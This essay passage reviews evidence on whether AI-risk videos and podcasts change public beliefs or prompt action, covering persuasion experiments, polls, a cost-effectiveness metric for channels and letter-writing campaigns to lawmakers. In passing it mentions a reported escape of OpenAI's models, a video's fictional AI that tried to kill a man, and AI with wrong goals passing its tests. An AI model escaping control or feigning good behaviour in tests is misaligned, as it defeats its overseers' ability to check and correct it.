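The most serious charge is that such talk encourages violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Industry figures, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posts about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

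If the accused wrote the posts, he may have been interested in extinction risk, but they don't establish whether he attacked the house, or why. The case hadn't reached trial by 8 July, when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had scheduled his preliminary hearing and that more about his mental health had emerged in court that day. Even if prosecutors prove that he feared extinction, it would be hard to separate the influence of a bestselling book from that of an illness, and almost none of the book's readers have attacked anyone.

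Lehane also stands to gain from the argument, because blaming "doomers" discredits people who want to restrict his company. But the worry has some basis, because someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill everyone could decide that violence is self-defence. Creators can't control what every viewer does with a warning, but they can oppose violence explicitly, suggest lawful ways to act, and avoid telling an audience of 10 million that an AI has tried to kill a man when that man was fictional.

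## Does it change what people believe?

Viewers sometimes comment that a video changed how they see the future, and a few guests, such as Levitt, have changed their minds on air. These people may be unusual, since someone whose views didn't change has little reason to say so. To measure a video's effect on typical viewers, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to watch it and compare them with a control group that doesn't. They would also have to use a real video or episode and question everyone again weeks later to see whether any change lasted.

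In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and randomly encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators between August and December 2024. Some of these creators were mainly political, and others mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion. They encouraged another group to follow creators who almost never mentioned politics, and gave a control group no encouragement. The strongest encouragement was a fortnightly quiz that paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' videos.

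People who took the quizzes watched 11 to 15 videos per creator and learned more about politics. The progressive creators moved their new followers' opinions to the left by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 54th or 58th percentile. The shift was clearest just before the election, but it still affected which causes people gave money to in January. Creators who rarely discussed politics had about as much effect with far fewer political videos, which is encouraging for someone like Janet Oganah, who wants to start viewers on everyday tips and lead them to the topic of extinction risk.

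The people who followed non-political creators moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because these people were spending more time on social media while conservative posts were doing well. Without this group, the study would have underestimated the progressive creators' effect.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have run a trial like this with a creator who covers AI risk. The existing studies mostly test articles or single sentences, and participants answer questions within minutes.

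### Before and after a message

The earliest of these studies came from Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the public to know about threats to humanity's survival. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten groups of 50 people, all American or Dutch, who each read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 percent beforehand to 20.3 percent afterwards. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

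In December 2022, one group watched an actual creator's video, "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E" by PewDiePie, one of the most popular people on YouTube. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the video from the effect of answering the same question twice. People who have just watched a warning about AI can also easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it, which psychologists call a demand effect.

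The Observatory didn't check whether the change lasted, although it cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. One reader of *Paper summary* warned that people on Prolific, the online panel that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and educated. The advantage of video is also uncertain, because the videos and articles had different speakers and made different points. *Let’s Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with written versions, and the video didn't produce the strongest emotional response. That is weak evidence about a presenter as engaging as Floyd, but it is a reason not to assume that video always works better.

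Demand effects are an even bigger problem in a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He had 100 Americans each spend about three minutes reading one of four texts about the dangers of AI, then asked how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned. All four texts were warnings, so he had no control group, and the question practically invited people to report a change. Twenty participants were his friends and relatives.

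AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents gave their P(doom), read one of eleven short arguments and then gave their P(doom) again. In the largest poll, 20 percent raised their figure, 15 percent lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 points.

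One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that presented AI's growing role in music production as a threat to humanity. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. It was among the worst at raising P(doom), but its overall results were similar to the others'. So some of the change in belief that such surveys record is probably noise, and people's ratings of an argument don't reliably show whether it made sense to them.

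The first AI Impacts poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their P(doom) while seven raised it. Even a good argument may lose much of its effect when the audience sees objections without replies. This matters for scripted videos because their writers choose which objections to include. In a debate, the speaker at least has a chance to answer them.

### Fear and hope

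A master's student at the University of Oxford came closer to a proper trial by randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles said that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, another emphasised promising work to reduce it, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

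The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But they also found it less credible than readers found the other articles, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, and that seemed to matter more than how frightened they were. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in AI development. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

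The control group makes this better evidence than most, though it doesn't rule out demand effects. The student used only one article for each mood, so some other difference between the articles could explain the result. She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some results are flukes. She questioned people only once, right after they read the article.

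Shapira thinks somebody has to frighten people, and on this evidence fear does raise their estimates of the danger. But a video meant to win support for a law probably also has to convince viewers that the law would help. The ending of AI in Context's video on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with its point about nuclear weapons, makes more sense as an attempt to do that than as simple reassurance.

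### Extinction or jobs?

The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise concern about AI, wanted to know which subjects would get people to sign a petition or write to a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

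Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and did badly in every demographic group, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast AI could improve, and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine them.

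The method forces people to choose, so something had to come last even if everyone found all 18 messages persuasive. It also doesn't measure whether a message changes anyone's beliefs. Three sentences are a small sample of what a creator could say about extinction, and one badly chosen sentence can pull down a theme's average, as an odd message about AI as a therapist did for mental health. The jobs theme may also be less useful to campaigners than it looks. In Seismic's focus groups, people worried about losing work but mostly saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political issue.

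Other research does find an advantage for concrete stories. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake or a dangerous chatbot. Stories about one victim raised concern more than versions with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction has no individual victim to describe, so creators tend to invent a scenario, as AI 2027 does. Spartz's "murder" video may have done so well partly because it had a victim, Kyle Johnson, though he was also fictional.

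Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that messages about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This is evidence against Marcus and Lennard's fear that talking about extinction makes people care less about other harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding covers individuals, not institutions. A regulator with a limited budget could neglect present harms even if the public worries about both.

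### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who had collected objections from colleagues, and then took audience questions. This format resembles a podcast interview much more than a short text on a screen does.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people who took an anonymous survey before and after the event. The extinction question was adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, with an added instruction to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. How much people's answers changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing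 about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two experts, 20 percent of the group, lowered their estimates, so their change is not evidence that experts in general would become less worried. The pattern among the other groups is stronger. All the groups started with similar estimates, so it can't be that newcomers had more room to move. Newcomers were hearing many of the arguments for the first time, as Levitt was on Doom Debates, while people who had followed the subject for years had presumably already made up their minds about those arguments.

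The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and its estimates were already about ten times the 5 percent that the typical researcher gave in 2023. About half of the 180 people present aren't in the results, and anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them couldn't take the second survey. There was no control group, and people described their familiarity only after an hour of discussion, which might have changed how much they thought they had known. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, were the two people on stage. They acknowledge most of these limitations, including that people may have felt pressure to give a higher figure.

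### Why the results seem to conflict

At Harvard, Soares raised estimates of extinction risk, yet Seismic found that extinction performed worst of its six themes. Both findings can be right because they measured different things. A listener may decide that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and still be more willing to sign a petition about the chatbot her son uses than one about extinction.

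Existential Risk Observatory's second study found that belief and worry are only loosely connected. In April 2023, the organisation gave seven news items to groups of 50 Americans, and this time it also asked how concerned they were on a scale from 0 to 10.

| News item | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
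| CNN video | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC video | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 4 points | 0.9 |

The two *Time* articles raised concern equally, but Yudkowsky's raised the estimated probability of extinction almost three times as much as the other. The Fox News video raised that estimate about twice as much as the Fox News article but raised concern slightly less. With only 50 people per group, some of these differences are surely due to chance, and a few very high answers can pull up an average. Still, the most effective item depends on whether the measure is concern or the estimate of extinction.

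Hou and colleagues found something similar when 97 people read a set of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. But the results were inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI, the belief the extinction argument depends on most.

To support a policy, people have to think that the danger is real, that the government is competent to act and that the policy won't cost too much. That is probably why, at Oxford, appeals to hope won as much support for regulation as appeals to fear, even though they raised people's sense of the risk less.

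Experiments can overstate the effect of a typical view, because paid participants usually have to finish what they are given, whereas the average viewer watched only 29 percent of AI in Context's AI 2027 video. They can also understate a show's effect on regular listeners, who may hear the same trusted host every week for a year. In the study by Chmel and colleagues, the creators seemed most persuasive to people who felt connected to them, and that attachment takes longer than one sitting to develop.

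### What can polls tell us?

By late 2026, polls showed wide concern that AI could threaten human survival. The polls can't show whether creators who had spent years warning about extinction contributed to this concern, though those creators might reasonably hope they did.

Concern about AI was already common before most of the specialist shows existed. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, in which 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That was about a year before Doom Debates began and two years before AI in Context's first long video. In 2025, after a lot of publicity about extinction, Trippenbach and colleagues found that around 60 percent of people in various polls were worried about losing control of AI, and that this share had held steady. People also ranked AI well below problems such as war and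 unemployment.

The figures depend heavily on the question. In December 2022, before showing people its articles and videos, the Observatory asked them to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century. Only about 7 percent mentioned AI. People agree with a statement about AI much more easily than they think of AI unprompted. Wilson cites a 2023 survey in which 22 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI was moderately likely within 50 years, but 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI risks. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* found that most Americans disagreed with the gloomiest statements about AI. A high figure in late 2026 therefore can't show a rise unless an earlier poll asked the same question in the same way.

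Even a real rise would have several possible causes. The reported escape of OpenAI's models, the appeal by AI companies' employees and Coxon's resignation all happened within a few months in 2026. Someone who told a pollster that autumn that AI might threaten humanity could have got the idea from any of these, or from using a chatbot that had become alarmingly good at their job. Podcasts discussed the same events, so even someone who heard about them from Shapira might have been reacting to the events themselves.

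The same difficulty arose in early 2023. In Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of people who mentioned AI unprompted rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Observatory suggests that press coverage of ChatGPT was responsible. But the release of GPT-4, the Bankless interview and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* also came in those months, and the surveys can't separate their effects from those of the press coverage.

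People who are already worried about AI are more likely to listen to these shows, so comparing listeners with non-listeners wouldn't show whether the shows changed what people believe. Creators may also have influenced the public indirectly, by giving journalists and other hosts a version of the argument to repeat. A poll would miss that influence, since the people affected might never have heard of the creator.

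### Belief and understanding

A viewer's P(doom) may rise because they trust a worried presenter or remember a frightening scene, even if they haven't understood the argument. Someone else may understand every step and reject the conclusion, as Hanson does. A study that counts only higher estimates as success would treat the first person as a better result than the second.

Researchers have done little to test comprehension. AI Impacts asked people whether they understood each argument, but people often think they understand things they can't explain. Hou and colleagues tested readers with questions after each article and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven out of nine right. Only three of the 100 people who had read about catastrophic risks failed, so most readers can evidently follow such articles when paid to. But the test was meant to exclude careless participants, and it didn't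 measure whether people who understood more became more or less worried.

Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial in June, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that comes closer to what is needed. They planned to randomly assign 1,500 people to watch an educational video on how technology can replace workers, one on how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated one on economics, and then check that they had understood it. But the trial is about jobs and doesn't use videos by independent creators.

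Even experts often don't know the basic ideas behind AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, and 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. A third knew as little about the alignment problem. Only about a tenth of those invited took the survey, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. But if many professionals don't know the central ideas, most people who watch one video probably can't explain them either.

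It wouldn't be hard to test whether people who watched the AI 2027 video understood the argument for AI risk. A month later, researchers could ask them and a control group to explain in their own words why an AI with the wrong goals might still behave well in its tests. If viewers came away with a P(doom) of 20 percent but couldn't answer, they would have learned mainly that Floyd is worried.

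## What does it achieve for the money, and does anyone act on it?

Donors have to decide which channels to fund without knowing what viewers understood or whether they changed their minds. How long people watched and what the videos cost are much easier to find out, and *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) used them to compare about ten channels. It followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a dollar does in global health and publishes its spreadsheets.

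Both men had a practical interest in the answer, since Chen works for Manifund, which had funded AI safety videos, and Abramovitch awards grants through it. In his introduction to Manifund's edition of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen writes that he wanted better estimates of what this money achieves and that Manifund might spend more on such work. He was also considering running a fellowship for video makers at Mox, a San Francisco venue whose pitch included a similar estimate of about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch, however, said his figures shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

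### How to score a minute

Abramovitch and Chen's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × agreement

The first three terms give viewer-minutes, the total time people spent watching. Some creators supplied their own figures. For the others, Abramovitch used a script to collect view counts and video lengths, and assumed that people watched a third of each video. The last three terms are his judgements.

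| Score | What it measures | What earns a 1 | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | How much the average viewer matters | A random sample of all humanity | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity | How important the message is and how well it gets across | The average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
| Agreement | How close the message is to the evaluator's values | The message the evaluator most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |

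The audience score can go far beyond its usual range. Abramovitch suggests a video seen only by the US president might deserve a billion. Trazzi's TikTok clips got 0.1 for fidelity, the score for conveying a message. Someone who most wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as useful, would give that call 0.5 for agreement. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might get −1 for agreement, so every minute of it would count against the channel.

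A QAVM score therefore depends on the evaluator as well as the video. Gary Marcus, who thinks talk of extinction does harm, could put his own values into the same spreadsheet and get a negative score for most of these channels. Abramovitch accepts this and invites people to copy the spreadsheet and change his numbers.

He divides by the channel's cost to get a score per dollar. He counts the value of unpaid work as part of that cost, and subtracts income from advertising and sponsors.

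### Robert Miles's row

Abramovitch estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching Miles's channel. He knew of about $300,000 in grants over three years, and assumed that ten years of work had cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million. That gives 31.6 minutes of viewing per dollar.

Michaël Trazzi complained that Miles's combined quality score was 60 times that of his own YouTube channel, which scored 0.2. Miles's combined score must therefore be 12. It is the product of his scores for audience (12), fidelity (1 by definition) and agreement, so his agreement score must be 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 380 QAVM per dollar.

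Miles replied that several of the inputs were wrong. YouTube's records for his channel showed 46.4 million minutes. Abramovitch had also left out his appearances on Computerphile, which Miles estimated at another 97.3 million. He didn't think he had ever received $1 million, and an AI research tool he consulted put his total funding at about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up by making videos. The table, which uses an audience score of 12 throughout, shows how much these choices matter.

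| Cost | What it covers | Viewer-minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Abramovitch's estimate for the channel | 32 | 380 |
| $1 million | YouTube's records for the channel | 46 | 560 |
| $1 million | The channel and Computerphile | 144 | 1,700 |
| $300,000 | The channel and Computerphile | 479 | 5,700 |

The last figure is 15 times the first. It is probably too high, since it leaves out the cost of years of Miles's time and whatever Computerphile spent on its side of the work. The middle rows still differ by a factor of three, even though this is the best-known channel in the field.

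### Better value than the Super Bowl?

According to Abramovitch, good channels produce about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. The most cost-effective channels were Spartz's channel Species and Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast about AI. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes also ranked near the top, while long podcasts and short clips did worse. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth in cost-effectiveness because it spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

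Cognitive Revolution did well partly because of how the method treats income. Abramovitch put its costs over two years at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, then divided by the $250,000 difference, which makes its score three times what it would be if he had divided by total costs. If the show had broken even, he would have been dividing by zero. He acknowledges that the revenue "somewhat breaks" his formulas. A donor needs to know what another $50,000 would add, and a show that can pay for itself might not need the money.

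Abramovitch compared the channels with three other ways of buying attention:

- Paying people the average world income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar.
- Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, which works out at 8 minutes per dollar.
- A 30-second advertisement in the 2025 Super Bowl cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, so it bought 7.5 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch rounded this to 8, then gave the mostly American audience a score of 3, for a total of 24 QAVM.

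On Abramovitch's original figures, Miles's channel delivered about four times as many minutes per dollar as the Super Bowl advertisement, and about 16 times as many after adjusting for his quality scores. Most of the advantage therefore comes from his opinion of the viewers. In a later comment he suggested that an average American might deserve a 7, because American incomes are about seven times the world average. That would raise the advertisement's score to more than 50. On the other hand, he left out the cost of making the advertisement and didn't reduce its score for fidelity, even though 30 seconds is too short to explain the alignment problem.

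### A tenfold error on TikTok

Trazzi disputed Abramovitch's figures for him within a day. Abramovitch had listed Trazzi's TikTok account at 18 minutes per dollar, and Trazzi calculated that it should be 389. He later revised this to 160, based on 4.15 million minutes of viewing between 15 June and 10 September and a cost of $26,000.

Trazzi called the 18 quality-adjusted in his first comment and plain viewer-minutes in a later one. The later description must be right. His first correction assumed a cost of $8,000, so 389 plain minutes per dollar would come to 3.1 million minutes, which is plausible. If the 389 were quality-adjusted, people would have had to watch for 31 million minutes, because Abramovitch had given the account a combined quality score of 0.1. That is more than seven times the total Trazzi later reported.

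| | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Combined quality score | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, original data | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| TikTok, corrected data | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| TikTok, corrected data and Trazzi's scores | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Miles, original data | 32 | 12 | 380 |

With the corrected data, Trazzi's clips produced five times as many minutes of viewing per dollar as Miles's channel did on Abramovitch's estimate. They are still worse value than a Super Bowl advertisement if Abramovitch is right about their quality, but as good value as a successful YouTube channel if Trazzi's rating of his own work is right.

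The error arose because Abramovitch estimated viewer-minutes from the average length of a clip. He had asked Trazzi for the minutes on the day he planned to publish, but Trazzi was away from his laptop and sent views instead. Trazzi had offered to help if Abramovitch delayed publication, but Chen and Abramovitch preferred to publish early and correct mistakes in public.

They also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi first counted only the four weeks of work that a grant had covered. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks at the same rate, arguing that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. This is a good argument, and Trazzi accepted the $26,000 figure.

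### Whose attention is worth more?

Miles's audience score of 12 is three times that of Rational Animations and six times that of Trazzi's TikTok account. If Miles had the same audience score as Rational Animations, his original result would drop from about 380 QAVM per dollar to 126, below the range for good channels.

Abramovitch arrived at the 12 after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. He met about 46 of them at Mox and at a gathering called Taco Tuesday, and messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety. All of them named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. This struck Abramovitch because Miles's view counts were not especially high. He thinks 12 may be too low.

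Trazzi pointed out that Miles was for years almost the only person making such videos, so he was bound to come to mind first. He also argued that although the survey suggests people in San Francisco's AI circles have heard of Miles, it doesn't show that his average viewer is as valuable to the field as they are. Many viewers may have enjoyed a video and done nothing more, and Abramovitch wouldn't have met them at Mox. Abramovitch concedes that his sample leans towards San Francisco and AI safety.

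Abramovitch is surely right that audiences differ, though. He notes that the trading firm Jane Street pays a lot to advertise on mathematics channels with modest view counts, because it wants to hire the kind of people who watch them. A campaign that needs more alignment researchers has a similar reason to value Miles's viewers, while one that needs votes in Congress might prefer a channel with retired viewers.

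The survey also affected which shows Abramovitch scored. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, whose audience he considers the strongest of anyone's, with heads of state among Patel's fans. Abramovitch left Patel out because nobody in the survey had named him and few of his episodes were about AI safety. One commenter didn't see why this was necessary, since Abramovitch could have included Patel and applied the quality scores as usual.

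### Is the hundredth minute worth as much as the first?

The formula values one person's hour the same as sixty people's first minute. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, doubted this and said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video. He thought short clips had done badly only because Abramovitch chose to count minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about Kaufman's example, but said he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over 100 million for two minutes. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video.

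The corrected TikTok data weaken Kaufman's explanation, because Trazzi's clips did very well on minutes and badly only on quality. But Kaufman is probably right that later minutes are worth less. Some evidence comes from Spartz, who supports long videos and suggested advertising rates as a measure of a creator's influence. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute video about $4, so four times the length brought in less than twice the money. Spartz also says that views of short clips are worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers than those of long videos. However, advertisers care about sales and may be poor judges of who will worry about superintelligence.

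Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, which counts a glance the same as a full hour of viewing. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217 views per dollar, followed by AI in Context with 36, Miles with 7 and Doom Debates with 1. Counting minutes and counting views are both crude, and a donor who used only one would not see how much the ranking depends on that choice.

Shapira complained that the method undervalues young shows, which spend money on future growth. Abramovitch refused to count growth that hadn't happened yet, because every creator would predict a lot of it. Both points are fair, but the figures probably overstate what new channels as a group achieve for the money. They cover only channels that survived long enough for people to name them, and a donor backing a beginner also has to allow for the beginners who gave up.

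### What is an hour of viewing worth?

In the 80,000 Hours retrospective, Messinger guesses that an hour spent watching the organisation's videos is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. But they are also less likely to have found the organisation without the video, which makes each hour of viewing more valuable.

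By her guess, the AI 2027 video, at 11 cents per hour, costs between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. For the MechaHitler video, at 39 cents, the range is $1.17 to $117. Messinger thinks that even if an hour of video is worth only 1/300 of an hour's reading, the cost would be towards the lower end of what 80,000 Hours accepts from other programmes. She may be right, but if the value of an hour is uncertain by a factor of 100, knowing the production cost to the nearest cent helps little.

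A student at the University of California, Berkeley, applied for $14,800 on Manifund to replace some of the guesses with measurements. The student planned eight watch parties with ten paid viewers each, to see what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score about 50 videos for accuracy and depth, using criteria that four experts had reviewed. The student would then look for a link between these results and ordinary YouTube statistics, so that funders could estimate understanding from figures they already have. The listing contains no results.

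The project would at least test comprehension. But 80 people who sign up for watch parties in Berkeley are likely to resemble the people Abramovitch met in San Francisco. Paid viewers in a room with others will also watch more attentively than somebody at home with a phone. The plan doesn't include checking months later whether any of them acted on what they saw.

### Counting emails

One commenter compared QAVM to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. Abramovitch more or less agreed that minutes are only a stand-in. He wrote that donors are trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government.

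Trazzi responded with *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), in which he proposed counting views instead of minutes and multiplying the views by Abramovitch's three scores and by the share of views that lead to an action. He also added scores for originality and for work that few others are doing.

Trazzi's main example is a video of 30 May 2025 by Siliconversations, then a little-known YouTube channel. It showed viewers how to email their representatives in 17 seconds with a tool from ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi believes, from talking to people involved, that Rational Animations' video with ControlAI led to far fewer emails, although it had 1.4 million views. He thinks the Siliconversations video led to so many because its whole point was to get viewers to send them, rather than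 just to discuss AI risk in general and leave a link in the comments.

That is a useful lesson for anyone who wants emails, but a wider audience might not respond at the same rate. People who click on a video with "This 17-Second Trick" in its title are probably willing to spend 17 seconds, and Trazzi picked the example because it had done so well.

His formula multiplies all its factors together, so a video with no call to action scores zero, even if it were a Miles explainer that led somebody to become an alignment researcher five years later. Trazzi acknowledges the problem and suggests comparing videos only with others that have the same purpose, such as introducing people to the subject or persuading them to act. Donors would still have to decide how to divide their money between those purposes. At 80,000 Hours, Messinger wants viewers of its channel to act on what they have learned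 but isn't sure what they should do.

### Did anyone change career?

Most of the evidence on careers is anecdotal. Besides the three people who credited Miles, several people from AI safety organisations and training programmes have told Trazzi in person that they discovered the field through his podcast. Mox's pitch states that Miles has inspired "dozens of career changes", but it was written to attract support for a fellowship and gives no count.

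If Miles's work cost $1 million, each career change it led to cost about $333,000 if there were three, or about $28,000 if there were 36. Whether either figure is good value depends on what those people went on to do and whether they would have found the field anyway. A computer science student who watches Computerphile for fun might well have heard about alignment in a lecture or from a friend. Abramovitch thinks people often take one to three years to make a big career change after first encountering such ideas, and by then a video is only one of many influences.

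### Letters to lawmakers

Messages to politicians are easier to count. ControlAI reports that between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages about extinction risk, or about five per person. The total doesn't separate people who came from a creator's video from those who came through ControlAI's mailing list, its advertising or a friend.

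Some of the messages certainly came from other sources. Torchbearer Community, an activist group that works with ControlAI, has built a tool called MicroCommit, which has more than 1,500 users. The group says that it and ControlAI have sent 140,000 messages to lawmakers. This total probably overlaps heavily with ControlAI's own, so adding the two would count many messages twice. The Siliconversations video, the only creator video with a published count, led to 2,000 emails, little more than 1 percent of ControlAI's total.

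A rough upper limit on the share of viewers who acted is 1 percent. The SciShow episode and the Rational Animations video had about 3.2 million views between them, so even if all of ControlAI's 30,000 letter-writers had come from those two videos, they would amount to less than 1 percent of the views. The true share must be lower, because ControlAI also worked with creators on a dozen other videos. But a small share of a large audience can still send a lawmaker many messages, and ControlAI could show which creators prompted the most by publishing the number each video produced.

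### Did the letters work?

The best evidence on this is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), by two members of Torchbearer Community. They disclose a conflict of interest, since ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer and ControlAI had a chance to comment on a draft. They count 125 members of Britain's parliament and devolved legislatures who had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

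British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author estimate that these emails directly won over about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the others signed after ControlAI's staff approached them. About three employees worked on this in Britain, and they persuaded roughly half of the politicians they briefed who weren't already supporters. The low estimate for emails is surprising, since the writers had good reason to make the campaign look effective.

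At that rate, the 2,000 emails from Siliconversations' viewers would have won one or two signatures, even if all had gone to British politicians. Emails may also help in ways this estimate misses, such as by making a politician more willing to accept a meeting. Letter-writing has worked on a larger scale. From 2005, the environmental group Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their members of parliament in support of a climate law, which parliament passed in 2008. But the public already knew about climate change, and more than 100 organisations backed that campaign.

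Some politicians have also appeared on these channels, including Bill Foster on AI in Context and Bernie Sanders with Hank Green. Politicians who agree to talk about AI at length are presumably interested already, so their appearances are weak evidence that videos influenced them. ControlAI's most concrete result in parliament came through its own staff, who helped draft an amendment that would let the government order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a British MP who supports the campaign, proposed it in March 2026, and ten other members co-sponsored it. The House of Commons hadn't yet considered it when lgonza and the co-author published their assessment.
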